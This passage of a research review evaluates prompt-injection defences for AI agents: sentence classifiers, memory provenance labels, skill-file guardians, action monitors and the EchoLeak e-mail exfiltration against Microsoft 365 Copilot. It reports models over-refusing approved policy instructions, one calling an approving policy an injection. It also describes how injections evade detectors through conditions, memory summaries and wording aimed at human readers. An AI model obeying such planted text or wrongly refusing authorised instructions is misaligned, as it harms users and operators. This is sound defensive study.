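Reading the two halves together increased compute by half. The later savings came from newer models, more efficient software and the screening. They show that a builder can limit total compute by running the more demanding classifier rarely, but not that reading context takes little compute in itself. In the final system, a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to that classifier.

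The gain in robustness is less certain than the halved rate suggests. If the first two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different models, which may account for some of the difference.

Training a probe to judge a growing text raises a difficulty of its own. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

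wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵤ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions u, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Openings that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can pass them and still flag what follows. A monitor for agents would need something similar, because a session that ends in an injection usually starts with ordinary work. None of Anthropic's tests involved text planted by a third party, however, so the benefit for prompt injection remains a reasonable guess.

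### Conditional instructions

A conditional instruction can appear in full in one passage, where a detector on the second rung can read it, so it is the easiest of the three kinds to find from text alone. It is harder to detect by running the agent on a masked or known task because, as Chang and colleagues note, the instruction stays inactive unless the test happens to meet its condition.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested detectors on 1,870 documents with conditional injections and 3,998 harmless ones. They also measured attack success in simulated agents, where an undefended Llama 3.3 70B carried out 34.3% of the attacks. They then retrained the detectors on conditional injections and repeated both tests.

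| Detector | Caught at 1% false alarms, before → after retraining | Attack success in agents, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% → 87.8% | 22.7% → 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% → 89.5% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% → 99.2% | 9.7% → 29.2% |

The retrained detectors received no additional context, so much of the original failure came from not using evidence already in their input. Only PIShield performed worse in agents after retraining. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to retraining it on inputs cut to 256 tokens and then running it on inputs of up to 4,096, which is another effect of window size.

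The improvement probably wouldn't carry over fully to a real mailbox. The same program generated the training and test attacks, and the researchers say the gains apply only to attacks of that kind. The harmless training texts were ordinary e-mails, with no special effort to include legitimate conditional instructions such as "If the client calls, forward her the contract." A detector could therefore do well by learning to recognize the form of a conditional command without learning who is allowed to give one.

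Delay also weakened a target model's own resistance. SecAlign-70B followed none of the immediate injections in these tests but 11.8% of the conditional ones, always after the condition was met. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that this happened because the instruction had by then become part of the trusted conversation history.

Sometimes the text contains no recognizable instruction when it arrives. *DriftNet* reports that its detector, which reads an agent's whole log, missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms in 1,722 logs. The agent carried out eight of the 12 missed attacks only after a delay. In nine of the 12, the tool output labelled as the source of the injection looked routine, and any sign of the attack in the text came later.

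### Instructions stored in memory

Many agents have a language model summarise each session when it ends, then store the summary for later. Software usually retrieves these memories by their similarity to the current task and, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, never checks whether their source is trustworthy.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that summarising can remove suspicious wording and the evidence of where the text came from. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of the summaries presented outside material as the user's own history, an established procedure or something similar. In another set of scenarios, the agent later took the unauthorised action in 93.3% of cases, with or without a prompt-injection filter. The filter had little to detect because the summaries read like ordinary notes.

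Xu and colleagues' remedy is a label that the surrounding software attaches to each memory and the language model can't edit. A claim in memory gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(sources)

Before the agent acts, a separate check compares this authority with the action's risk. Outside material may support reading something, but a purchase or password change needs the user's recorded confirmation. No unauthorised high-risk action passed this check in the tests. That result is nearly true by definition, because the check forbids exactly the actions that counted as successful attacks. It also depends on correct labels. The harmless test cases already had confirmations attached, so the tests don't show how often real users would have to confirm an action.

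*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) offers better evidence because it tested a similar defence against four attack methods published by other researchers. With the defence, none of 1,152 attempts succeeded, compared with 38.2% without a defence, and the agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks either way. However, the defence doesn't stop a planted memory from biasing an answer.

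Source labels seem to work less well when they are only one of several factors. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studied false statements planted in memory, which contain no instructions. Screening the content rejected none of the 360 statements, and ranking memories partly by source did no better than no defence.

Detectors do better when they check text before the agent stores it, if the text openly asks the agent to remember something. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), probes trained on only 125 documents reached an area under the curve above 0.95. According to Chang and colleagues, that benchmark's injections had no condition and were unrelated to the user's request, which probably made them easier to recognise. When a bad memory gets through, an investigator can search old logs for the session that created it. *AgentTracer* (2026) reports finding the right entry point in over 85% of 45 such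 cases, but describes the result as exploratory.

### The price of accumulation

A monitor that accumulates evidence has more chances to raise a false alarm in every session, and its threshold depends on typical session length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample when it used a threshold carried over from another dataset. With new thresholds, versions of the monitor flagged between 0% and 20% of about 1,000 harmless conversations.

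Waiting for more evidence also delays the decision. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) compares a detector that classifies completed sessions with one that must classify a session before the agent sends anything out. The first had an area under the curve of 0.990 and the second had 0.934, but only the second can prevent the harm.

Longer inputs take more computation to process. Models can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of the input stays the same, but Azarafrooz notes that a monitor loses this benefit if it keeps reordering its most suspicious fragments. Brown and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation by reviewing few requests, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

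The monitor must eventually discard some of what it has collected. Six testers spent two months attacking Brown and colleagues' system and found, among other faults, that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false alarms. The researchers then removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious items. Discarding evidence by age is also risky. In the experiments on long-term memory, planted memories still worked in 51% to 61% of cases without a defence, even with up to eight other sessions in between. A builder could let suspicion fade but keep each source label as long as the memory itself, because a note copied from a stranger's web page doesn't become the user's own with time.

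## Trials in working agents: what adding context gains and costs

Many of the tests so far scored detectors on individual texts. Trials that run the whole agent also show how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks fail.

### A detector that measures what each sentence adds

Liu and colleagues call their sentence classifier CAD, short for context-aware detection. It relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers that reflects its meaning. Let φ be that model, q the user's request, s a whole tool output and s₋ⱼ the same output without sentence j. CAD handles each sentence in five steps:

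1. Embed the sentence alone, which gives φ(sⱼ).
2. Embed the request followed by the whole output, which gives φ([q; s]).
3. Embed the same text without the sentence, and subtract the result from φ([q; s]).
4. Join the list from step 1 to the list from step 3.
5. Feed the joined list to a small neural network, which returns the probability that the sentence is malicious.

The network's input is therefore

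xⱼ = φ(sⱼ) ‖ ( φ([q; s]) − φ([q; s₋ⱼ]) )

where ‖ means placing one list after the other. The first half represents the sentence itself. The second half represents how the sentence changes the meaning of the request and output together. In a list of hotels, one more price should change that meaning very little, while a demand for a bank transfer should change it more. If the probability is above 0.5, the software deletes the sentence and passes on the rest.

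Liu and colleagues trained the small network but not the embedding model. A language model wrote the training data, using examples from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. It first wrote harmless documents, then user requests and malicious sentences separately for each document. The researchers inserted the malicious sentences at random points and paired every version of a document with every request.

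Because of this pairing, original sentences are always labeled harmless and inserted ones malicious, whichever request comes with them. The data therefore contain no case like the report example, where the request determines whether the agent should follow a sentence. The request may still help the network detect off-topic text. CAD receives no information about who wrote each sentence.

### Comparison with ten other defences

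The main trials used agents built on GPT-4o-mini, and trials with two other models gave similar results. Two of the ten other defences only change the agent's prompt. Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool output, and Spotlighting puts markers around outside text. Six others filter the text: Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard, Protect AI's classifier, PromptLocate, the detector by Chen and colleagues (listed as Segment), and DataFilter, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. The last two, Progent and DRIFT, limit what the agent may do with its tools.

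The fixed attacks use a standard AgentDojo message that presents the attacker's request as important. For the adapted attacks, the program AutoDojo used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, with the results against the defended agent as feedback. The table gives clean utility and attack success as percentages.

| Defence | AgentDojo: clean utility | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | AgentDyn: clean utility | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
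|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| Sandwich | 59.4 | 44.3 | 36.9 | 53.3 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Spotlighting | 58.9 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 47.3 | 34.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 36.7 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 | 33.8 | 40.0 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| PromptLocate | 60.5 | 43.8 | 21.0 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 33.6 |
| Segment | 57.1 | 53.8 | 22.9 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 32.0 |
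| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Protect AI | 47.4 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| Progent | 62.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

CAD stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo and most of the adapted ones, but lowered clean utility by about 8 points. This result somewhat overstates CAD's performance, because its training data imitated the same three AgentDojo environments that Liu and colleagues used for testing. On AgentDyn, a fairer test because it has different tools, tasks and attack goals, CAD still cut attack success from 50.0% to 3.5%. Progent did about as well as CAD against adapted attacks on AgentDojo and let the agent complete more ordinary tasks, but on AgentDyn the agent completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent.

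The adapted attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones against an agent with no defence, and also against Segment and PromptLocate. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, so the higher of the two rates is a better guide to the risk than the adapted rate alone.

The effects also differed widely between environments, which the averages don't show. In AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, CAD reduced the success of adapted attacks from 73.0% to 14.0% with no loss of clean utility. In its GitHub tasks, where only 12.8% of these attacks succeeded without CAD, CAD reduced their success to 8.3%, but clean utility fell from 65% to 50%.

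CAD added very little running time. Agents with it took 0.91 times as long as undefended ones on AgentDojo and 1.05 times as long on AgentDyn, compared with 2.25 and 3.20 times for DataFilter. The ratio below 1 may only mean that some agents processed less text or abandoned tasks sooner.

### Removing the context from the detector

To find out how much the context contributed, Liu and colleagues trained one version of CAD without the user's request and another without the sentences around the one it was judging. On AgentDojo this made little difference, and no measure varied by more than 6.6 points. The versions differed more on AgentDyn:

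| Version of CAD | Clean utility | Fixed attacks succeeding | Adapted attacks succeeding | Utility under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| Without the request | 28.3% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| Without the surrounding text | 16.7% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 11.1% |

Attacks succeeded less often when the classifier did not see the surrounding text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to heavier filtering, which also removes text the agent needs. If that is right, the surrounding text did little to help catch attacks and mainly kept legitimate sentences from being removed. A builder who compared versions only by attack success would choose the one that completes the fewest tasks.

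Some of these differences may be due to chance. Clean utility in each of AgentDyn's three environments is always a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 tasks in each. If so, the three clean scores correspond to 22, 17 and 10 tasks out of 60. Changing only the threshold also moved the full detector's score from 36.7% at the usual 0.5 to 18.3% at 0.25 and 23.3% at 0.75. A higher threshold deletes fewer sentences, so the drop at 0.75 is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

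Utility under attack covers more cases because each task appears with several injections. Under adapted attacks, the full detector scored between 14.0% and 19.3% across the three thresholds, and both reduced versions scored lower. The context therefore probably helps, but by less than the clean scores suggest.

The version without the surrounding text also lacks the subtraction step and embeds the request and the sentence directly, which may explain part of its weaker performance. No version used the sentence alone, which would have been the most direct test of what a context-free classifier can do with the same training.

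CAD can only keep or delete whole sentences. If an attacker puts an instruction inside a sentence the agent needs, CAD must either delete the useful information or let the instruction through. Liu and colleagues accept this limit because working with whole sentences takes little compute.

### The exchange rate between security and utility

Training on attacks written to escape detection makes CAD stricter. Liu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences, then trained the network further on a weighted sum of two errors:

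L = α · L(paraphrased) + (1 − α) · L(original)

A larger α gives the paraphrased attacks more weight. In the next table, the first row is CAD without this extra training.

| α | AgentDojo: clean utility | Adapted attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: clean utility | Adapted attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
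| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Reaching 0% on AgentDojo at α = 0.05 means completing about 16 fewer tasks in every 100, though Liu and colleagues describe the loss as modest. The same setting makes the AgentDyn agent almost useless. Altering the numbers in xⱼ directly, without writing any new text, gave nearly the same trade-offs with less computation.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose a share p of tasks come under attack, and one successful attack does as much harm as h failed tasks. A defence is worth having if

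p·h·(A₀ − A₁) > (1 − p)·(U₀ − U₁) + p·(V₀ − V₁)

where A is attack success, U is clean utility and V is utility under attack, with 0 for the undefended agent and 1 for the defended one. Under fixed attacks on AgentDyn, V was 35.7% without CAD and 27.3% with it. If one task in 100 comes under attack, CAD is worth having on these figures when a successful attack does more than about 21 times as much harm as a failed task. For adapted attacks the break-even point is about 38 times. An agent that can make payments probably exceeds both figures, but one that only summarises the news may not.

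### The same instruction, permitted and forbidden

Schmotz and colleagues kept an instruction's words the same and changed only its authority, which none of the trials above did. They used skill files. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a type of task such as making slides. The agent starts with a short description of each installed skill and opens the full file when the skill seems relevant. Third parties write many skills, and few users check them closely.

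Some of the instructions inserted in SKILL-INJECT, such as one to copy finished documents to a backup server, are legitimate in one company and harmful in another. For each of these, Schmotz and colleagues wrote one policy approving the action and one forbidding it, and added one or neither to the agent's standing rules. The agents faced 139 combinations of instruction and task. An ideal agent would carry out every approved instruction and no forbidden one, so the rates under the two policies would differ by 100 percentage points.

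| Model | Carried out when approved | With no policy | When forbidden | Approved minus forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 74.8% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53.2% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.3% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% | 36.7% | 33.1% | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 68.3% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 20.8 |
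| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 15.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 9.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30.9% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 6.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 26.6% | 7.2% | −5.8 |

No model came close to 100 points. Some had low attack success mainly because they rarely carried out these instructions at all. Haiku 4.5 followed only 2.9% of the forbidden instructions, but also only 12.2% of the approved ones.

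Opus 4.5 followed fewer instructions when the policy approved them than when it forbade them. In one published example, the model called the approving policy itself an injection, partly because the policy named the same outside server as the skill. Schmotz and colleagues tried other wordings for the start and end of the policies, but none reliably helped. The test policies may have looked less trustworthy than a real company's rules.

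Differences between companies' models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents received the policy in a project file rather than the system prompt, which may have given it less authority. An agent can also overlook an approved instruction in a long file, so 100% may not be attainable. Newer models resist injections much better than these 2025 ones, but a test that includes only forbidden instructions can't show whether they also follow the approved ones.

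### Screening skill files

A builder can also ask a language model to judge a skill before the agent uses it. Schmotz and colleagues gave seven models the skill files and asked whether they would recommend each skill. The models recommended 88% to 99% of the unaltered skills and 4% to 35% of those with an inserted instruction. Opus 4.5 distinguished the two groups very well, recommending 97.1% of the unaltered skills and 4.4% of the altered ones.

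When the judges also received a policy that approved the inserted instruction, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of the approved skills, and GPT-5.2-Codex recommended 4.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made better use of the policy, and its recommendations rose from 10.3% to 63.2%. A builder therefore has to test whether the chosen judge applies the policy.

In a follow-up paper, *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) put a second language model, called a guardian, between the agent and its skills. One version rewrites all the skill files in advance. The other answers the agent's requests for skill content while the agent works, but isn't told the user's task or the agent's plan.

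| Agent | Attack success: no guardian | Advance rewriting | During the task | Tasks completed: no guardian | Advance rewriting | During the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 72.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |

The 36.0% for an undefended Sonnet 4.5 is close to the 32.4% in SKILL-INJECT's table. This supports the table over the paper's text, which gives 41% to 79% for agents with no policy.

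A general security policy of 48 rules in the system prompt reduced Sonnet 4.5's rate only to 26.6%, and even a warning that named the exact attack left it at 23.0%. Removing the instruction before the agent read it was more effective than warning the agent.

These are large reductions, but Fujinuma and colleagues' main trials count every inserted instruction as an attack. None of these trials includes a company that has approved the backups, so a guardian that deleted every such instruction would get a perfect security score. Deleting them all wouldn't lower the task scores, because an agent can finish the slides without making the backup.

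Advance rewriting also changed the skills considerably. The guardian merged 150 supporting documents into the main skill files and lost about half the content of the slide-making skill. With no guardian, at least one version of the attack succeeded on 81.4% of 43 combinations chosen because rewording made them especially dangerous. This fell to 39.5% with advance rewriting and 18.6% with the guardian that worked during the task.

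### Checking the agent's next action

Detectors that wait until the agent proposes an action can use that action as further context. *AgentWatcher* uses a model's attention weights to find the outside text that most influenced the proposed action, and keeps three windows of about 210 tokens each. A small language model serves as the monitor. It receives these windows, a summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules, then gives a short explanation and a verdict.

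On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the checks in *AgentWatcher* reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 22% to 1%, while task completion without attacks fell from 73% to 71%. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 48.3% of the tasks. Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre processor, so *AgentWatcher* recommends checking only before risky actions, such as running shell commands or using stored passwords.

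The monitor's rules partly account for authority. One allows harmless instructions that the user's task requires. Another treats text from a source named in the task as harmless, which keeps the monitor from flagging many legitimate instructions. But this rule would also let the planted sentence in the report example through.

The monitor also raised false alarms. In one AgentDyn case, the user wanted a set of pencils, and the monitor flagged a colleague's harmless e-mail asking someone to buy a light bulb. The agent should have ignored that request and carried on buying the pencils.

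*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses more of the session. It keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions, divides each new text into spans, and labels each span harmless or suspicious. Before the agent takes an action that changes something, such as making a payment, the system traces every detail of the action back to the text that supports it. If part of that support is suspicious, the system checks whether the harmless text alone would justify the same detail. It also compares the action with limits drawn from the user's request. If it blocks the action, it gives the agent a hint for trying again.

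Weng and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, AgentLure, in which the agent has to find details of the task in outside text. A user might ask it to pay the latest electricity bill, for example, without stating the amount. These results are a selection from the comparison:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
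| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00 |
| InjecGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 1.56 |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88 |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24 |
| MELON, which reruns the agent with the task masked | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27 |

ARGUS has the best balance here, although the clean scores come from only 40 tasks, and it completed just two fewer than the agent with no defence. Under attack, it usually prevented the harmful action but completed the user's task only about a third of the time. When attackers had full knowledge of the system, their success rate rose to 5.9% overall and to 15.0% for misleading instructions passed between agents.

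Removing the step that labels spans raised attack success to 25.0% and clean utility to 95.0%, so that step provided most of the protection but also caused the agent to fail some tasks. In early trials, Weng and colleagues deleted every suspicious span, but the agent completed fewer tasks. They now keep those spans and intervene only when an action depends on one.

### Removing instructions from outside text

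DataFilter is a language model with eight billion parameters that takes the user's request and an outside text, then rewrites the text without the injections. Wang and colleagues considered deleting every imperative, but rejected the idea because some are harmless information, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. They instead trained the model to remove instructions unrelated to the user's task. DataFilter is therefore context-aware, although its purpose is to ensure that the agent never follows instructions in outside text.

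In Wang and colleagues' own trials with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, DataFilter reduced the success of the standard attack from 42.2% to 0.2%, and utility fell by an average of about one point across two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues retested DataFilter and also found little loss of utility on AgentDojo, but they found much weaker protection, especially against adapted attacks. On AgentDyn, adapted attacks succeeded in 31.8% of cases with DataFilter and 35.1% with no defence. One possible reason is that the injections in DataFilter's training data came from unrelated tasks, whereas an adapted attack can be worded to suit the user's request.

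*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the rule that an agent must never take instructions from outside material. Its classifier labels each token by whether it belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system, and the software deletes the tokens that do. The classifier does not receive the user's request or try to distinguish good instructions from bad. The software leaves instructions to human readers in place, so it should not delete a to-do list.

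On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CommandSans, which deletes only the words it flags, reduced attack success from 34.7% to 5.8%. Clean utility was 74.2%, compared with 69.1% without CommandSans. A similar classifier trained to find malicious injections, rather than any instruction to an AI, left attack success at 21.9%. A detector that stopped the agent at every alarm, instead of deleting the flagged words, prevented all the attacks but cut clean utility to 7.2%.

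Das and colleagues report no significant loss of utility, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, clean utility fell from 79.4% to 68.0%. That drop may be partly chance, but it is large enough for a builder to check. In a separate trial, experts made 360 attempts to inject instructions into an e-mail agent, and 2.8% succeeded. One of the successful attacks contained no explicit instruction to an AI, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are a limitation of their approach.

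The e-mail agent only had to summarise messages, so the experts' trial included no outside instructions that the agent was supposed to follow. Skill files would be much harder because they consist almost entirely of instructions to an AI, and CommandSans would probably delete nearly all of their text. In the report example, it would probably leave the sentence in place every time, even when an outsider had planted it, because the sentence isn't addressed to an AI. *PARSE* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that a classifier of this kind could also mistake legal wording in contracts, such as "shall", for a command to an AI.

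The table compares the four designs on AgentDojo, using each team's own figures for attack success and clean utility:

| Design | Context it receives | Attack success | Clean utility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWatcher | Request, action, rules | 22% → 1% | 73% → 71% | 8.2 seconds per check |
| ARGUS | Request, action, session record | 38.1% → 5.0% | 65.0% → 69.0% | 1.24 times the tokens, on AgentLure |
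| DataFilter | Request | 42.2% → 0.2% | About 1 point lower on average | 2.25 times the running time, in the retest |
| CommandSans | None | 34.7% → 5.8% | 69.1% → 74.2% | One pass of a small classifier |

These figures can't be used to rank the designs. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 22% of cases in *AgentWatcher* and 59.6% in the trials by Liu and colleagues, although both used AgentDojo. *AgentWatcher*'s figure comes from a random sample of 200 cases, while Liu and colleagues averaged results from three of AgentDojo's four environments. Results for Prompt Guard 2 also differ between trials. It reduced attack success from 42.2% to 25.9% in Wang and colleagues' trials, but only from 59.6% to 56.1% in Liu and colleagues' later ones. A builder choosing between these designs would have to test them on the same agent, with tasks that include instructions the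 agent is supposed to follow.

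## Reports from deployed systems: incidents, competitions and benchmark surveys

Researchers wrote or generated most of the attacks in the trials above, so those trials can't show what attackers send to agents in everyday use. The companies that run agents have some of that information. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use on people, more than simple override commands.

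### OpenAI's account

Early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. According to OpenAI, attackers began adding a plausible story after models became less likely to obey such text. OpenAI gives one example, an e-mail that outside researchers reported in 2025, which looks like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a reorganisation. The e-mail lists ordinary office tasks, but it also claims that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to process employee records and tells the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside site. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's e-mails about a new employee process.

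OpenAI says that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. It says that judging such a message amounts to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context". Here the missing context is whether anyone authorised the assistant. Two versions of Prompt Guard barely registered false claims of authorisation in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's e-mail pairs.

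The example is an explicit instruction, however. It mentions the assistant several times and tells it what to do, so a classifier such as CommandSans, which is trained to find any text addressed to an AI system, might well catch it. Unless the builder lets e-mails grant permissions, the filter doesn't need to check whether the claim of authorisation is true.

OpenAI concludes that builders should limit the harm a successful attack can do. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so separate software caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar check, called Safe Url, which checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. This kind of check works regardless of how the attacker worded the message, but it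 does not stop an attack that only makes an answer wrong.

OpenAI's description deserves to be taken seriously because the company can observe attacks on its own products that outsiders can't. But it doesn't report how many attacks it sees, what share are disguised or how often any given filter misses them. It also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. In December 2025, the company had already compared prompt injection to online scams and called it unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called that comparison misleading, and OpenAI has an interest in making it because its own product has the weakness. The advice to limit harm holds even if the comparison is wrong, because every filter tested so far misses some attacks.

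### Nine ways in which attacks differ

Chang and colleagues describe attacks with nine binary properties, which are more precise than the loose label "social engineering". They included a property only if changing it affects which defences can work or what those defences need to observe.

| Property | The two values | What a person needs to label it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | In one piece, or divided | The instruction |
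| Interpretability | Readable, or needs decoding | The instruction |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, or conditional | The instruction |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task, or related | The instruction and the task |
| Original task | Disrupted, or preserved | The instruction and the task |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | The instruction, the task and the available actions |
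| Visibility | Visible to the user, or hidden | The instruction and what the system displays |
| Agent state | No lasting change, or a change to memory or settings | The instruction and what the system stores |
| Source | Untrusted, or trusted | The system's trust policy |

A detector can catch an attack without labelling these properties. For example, an open override is suspicious whether or not it relates to the user's task. The labels are more useful to someone choosing a defence or describing a test.

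The taxonomy's nine properties don't include whether an instruction is explicit or implied, or whom it appears to address. A direct command and a hint like "The client still hasn't had the contract" could therefore receive the same nine labels. This means the taxonomy can't show how well a benchmark covers indirect requests, although it includes many other differences that affect detection.

Chang and colleagues applied it to six attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on real products:

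| Target | What happened | Distinctive properties |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent connected to GitHub | A public bug report led the agent to publish private data while it worked on the bug | On topic, task preserved |
| Claude with an installed skill | Invisible text in an altered copy of a legitimate skill led Claude to run a command | Trusted source, hidden |
| Command-line assistant on a Mac | Text in a spreadsheet changed the model's output, and the terminal program then leaked data | Conditional, changes only content |
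| Claude operating a computer | A set-up document contained a destructive command in code | Needs decoding |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A document led Copilot to save a malicious rule after the user's next reply | Conditional, changes memory |
| Devin, a coding agent | Two web pages each supplied part of the attack | Divided |

In the GitHub case, the user had asked the agent to deal with the bug report, so some of the report's instructions were authorised. A detector would have had to separate those from the request for private data. Chang and colleagues chose the six cases for their variety, so the cases can't show how common each type is.

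### What the benchmarks leave out

The same team labelled the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and two large competitions. Most of the attacks are visible, readable, unconditional and in one piece, and don't try to change the agent's memory. Attacks that differ in these ways appear mainly in benchmarks that researchers built to study them.

Nine properties with two values each give 144 possible pairs of values, such as "hidden and conditional". Of these pairs, 19 (13%) do not appear in any benchmark. Among the 36 pairs that combine the less common values of two properties, 15 (42%) are missing. These figures understate the gaps in coverage, because a pair counts as covered if it appears in one benchmark, and some attacks depend on three or more properties together.

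LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different prompts, but Chang and colleagues labelled only its four basic scenarios. Although the benchmark covers a narrow range of scenarios, it tests a text classifier more broadly than the labels indicate, because the wording of the prompts matters a great deal to such a classifier.

Chang and colleagues tested how much the mix of attacks matters, using 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, each with one attack. A language model rewrote the attacks to be conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at the content of an action or answer. Against an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna, none of the original attacks succeeded, with or without a defence, but 17.5% of the rewritten attacks succeeded without one.

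A DeBERTa classifier and PromptArmor, a language model that removes injected text, each reduced the number of successful attacks from seven to three out of 40 (7.5%). With so few cases, this reduction is a rough estimate. The agent completed 40% of the users' tasks with the classifier and 90% with PromptArmor. No attacks succeeded on the original set, so anyone who had run only that test would have found no difference in security between the defences.

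A detector's published score is an average over the attacks in its test. Without a breakdown by attack type, developers cannot tell whether the score applies to their system. For example, results for stored instructions matter for an assistant that keeps memories, but not for a program that only summarises single documents.

### EchoLeak, a message worded for its human reader

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's e-mail and files. An outsider only had to send the user an e-mail. If Copilot later retrieved it while answering the user's question, private information could leave the organisation without the user clicking on anything.

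Microsoft had a classifier to stop injected instructions from reaching the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the EchoLeak e-mail got past it because the instructions appeared to be for the employee who received it and never mentioned an AI. Similarly, the mother in Clark and Carlson's example speaks to her baby to make a request of the father. Ravia calls detecting such an e-mail "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

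A classifier can't flag every instruction to an employee, but the message also referred to private information from outside the e-mail, and Ravia considers such a reference the main warning sign. A detector could pick up part of that sign from the words, but to judge it properly it would also need to know that the sender was an outsider and that the information belonged to the organisation.

Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic training data. If that is right, the classifier failed partly because it lacked context and partly because it didn't use evidence it had. We can't tell from one successful message how much each fault contributed, or how many other attacks the classifier had stopped.

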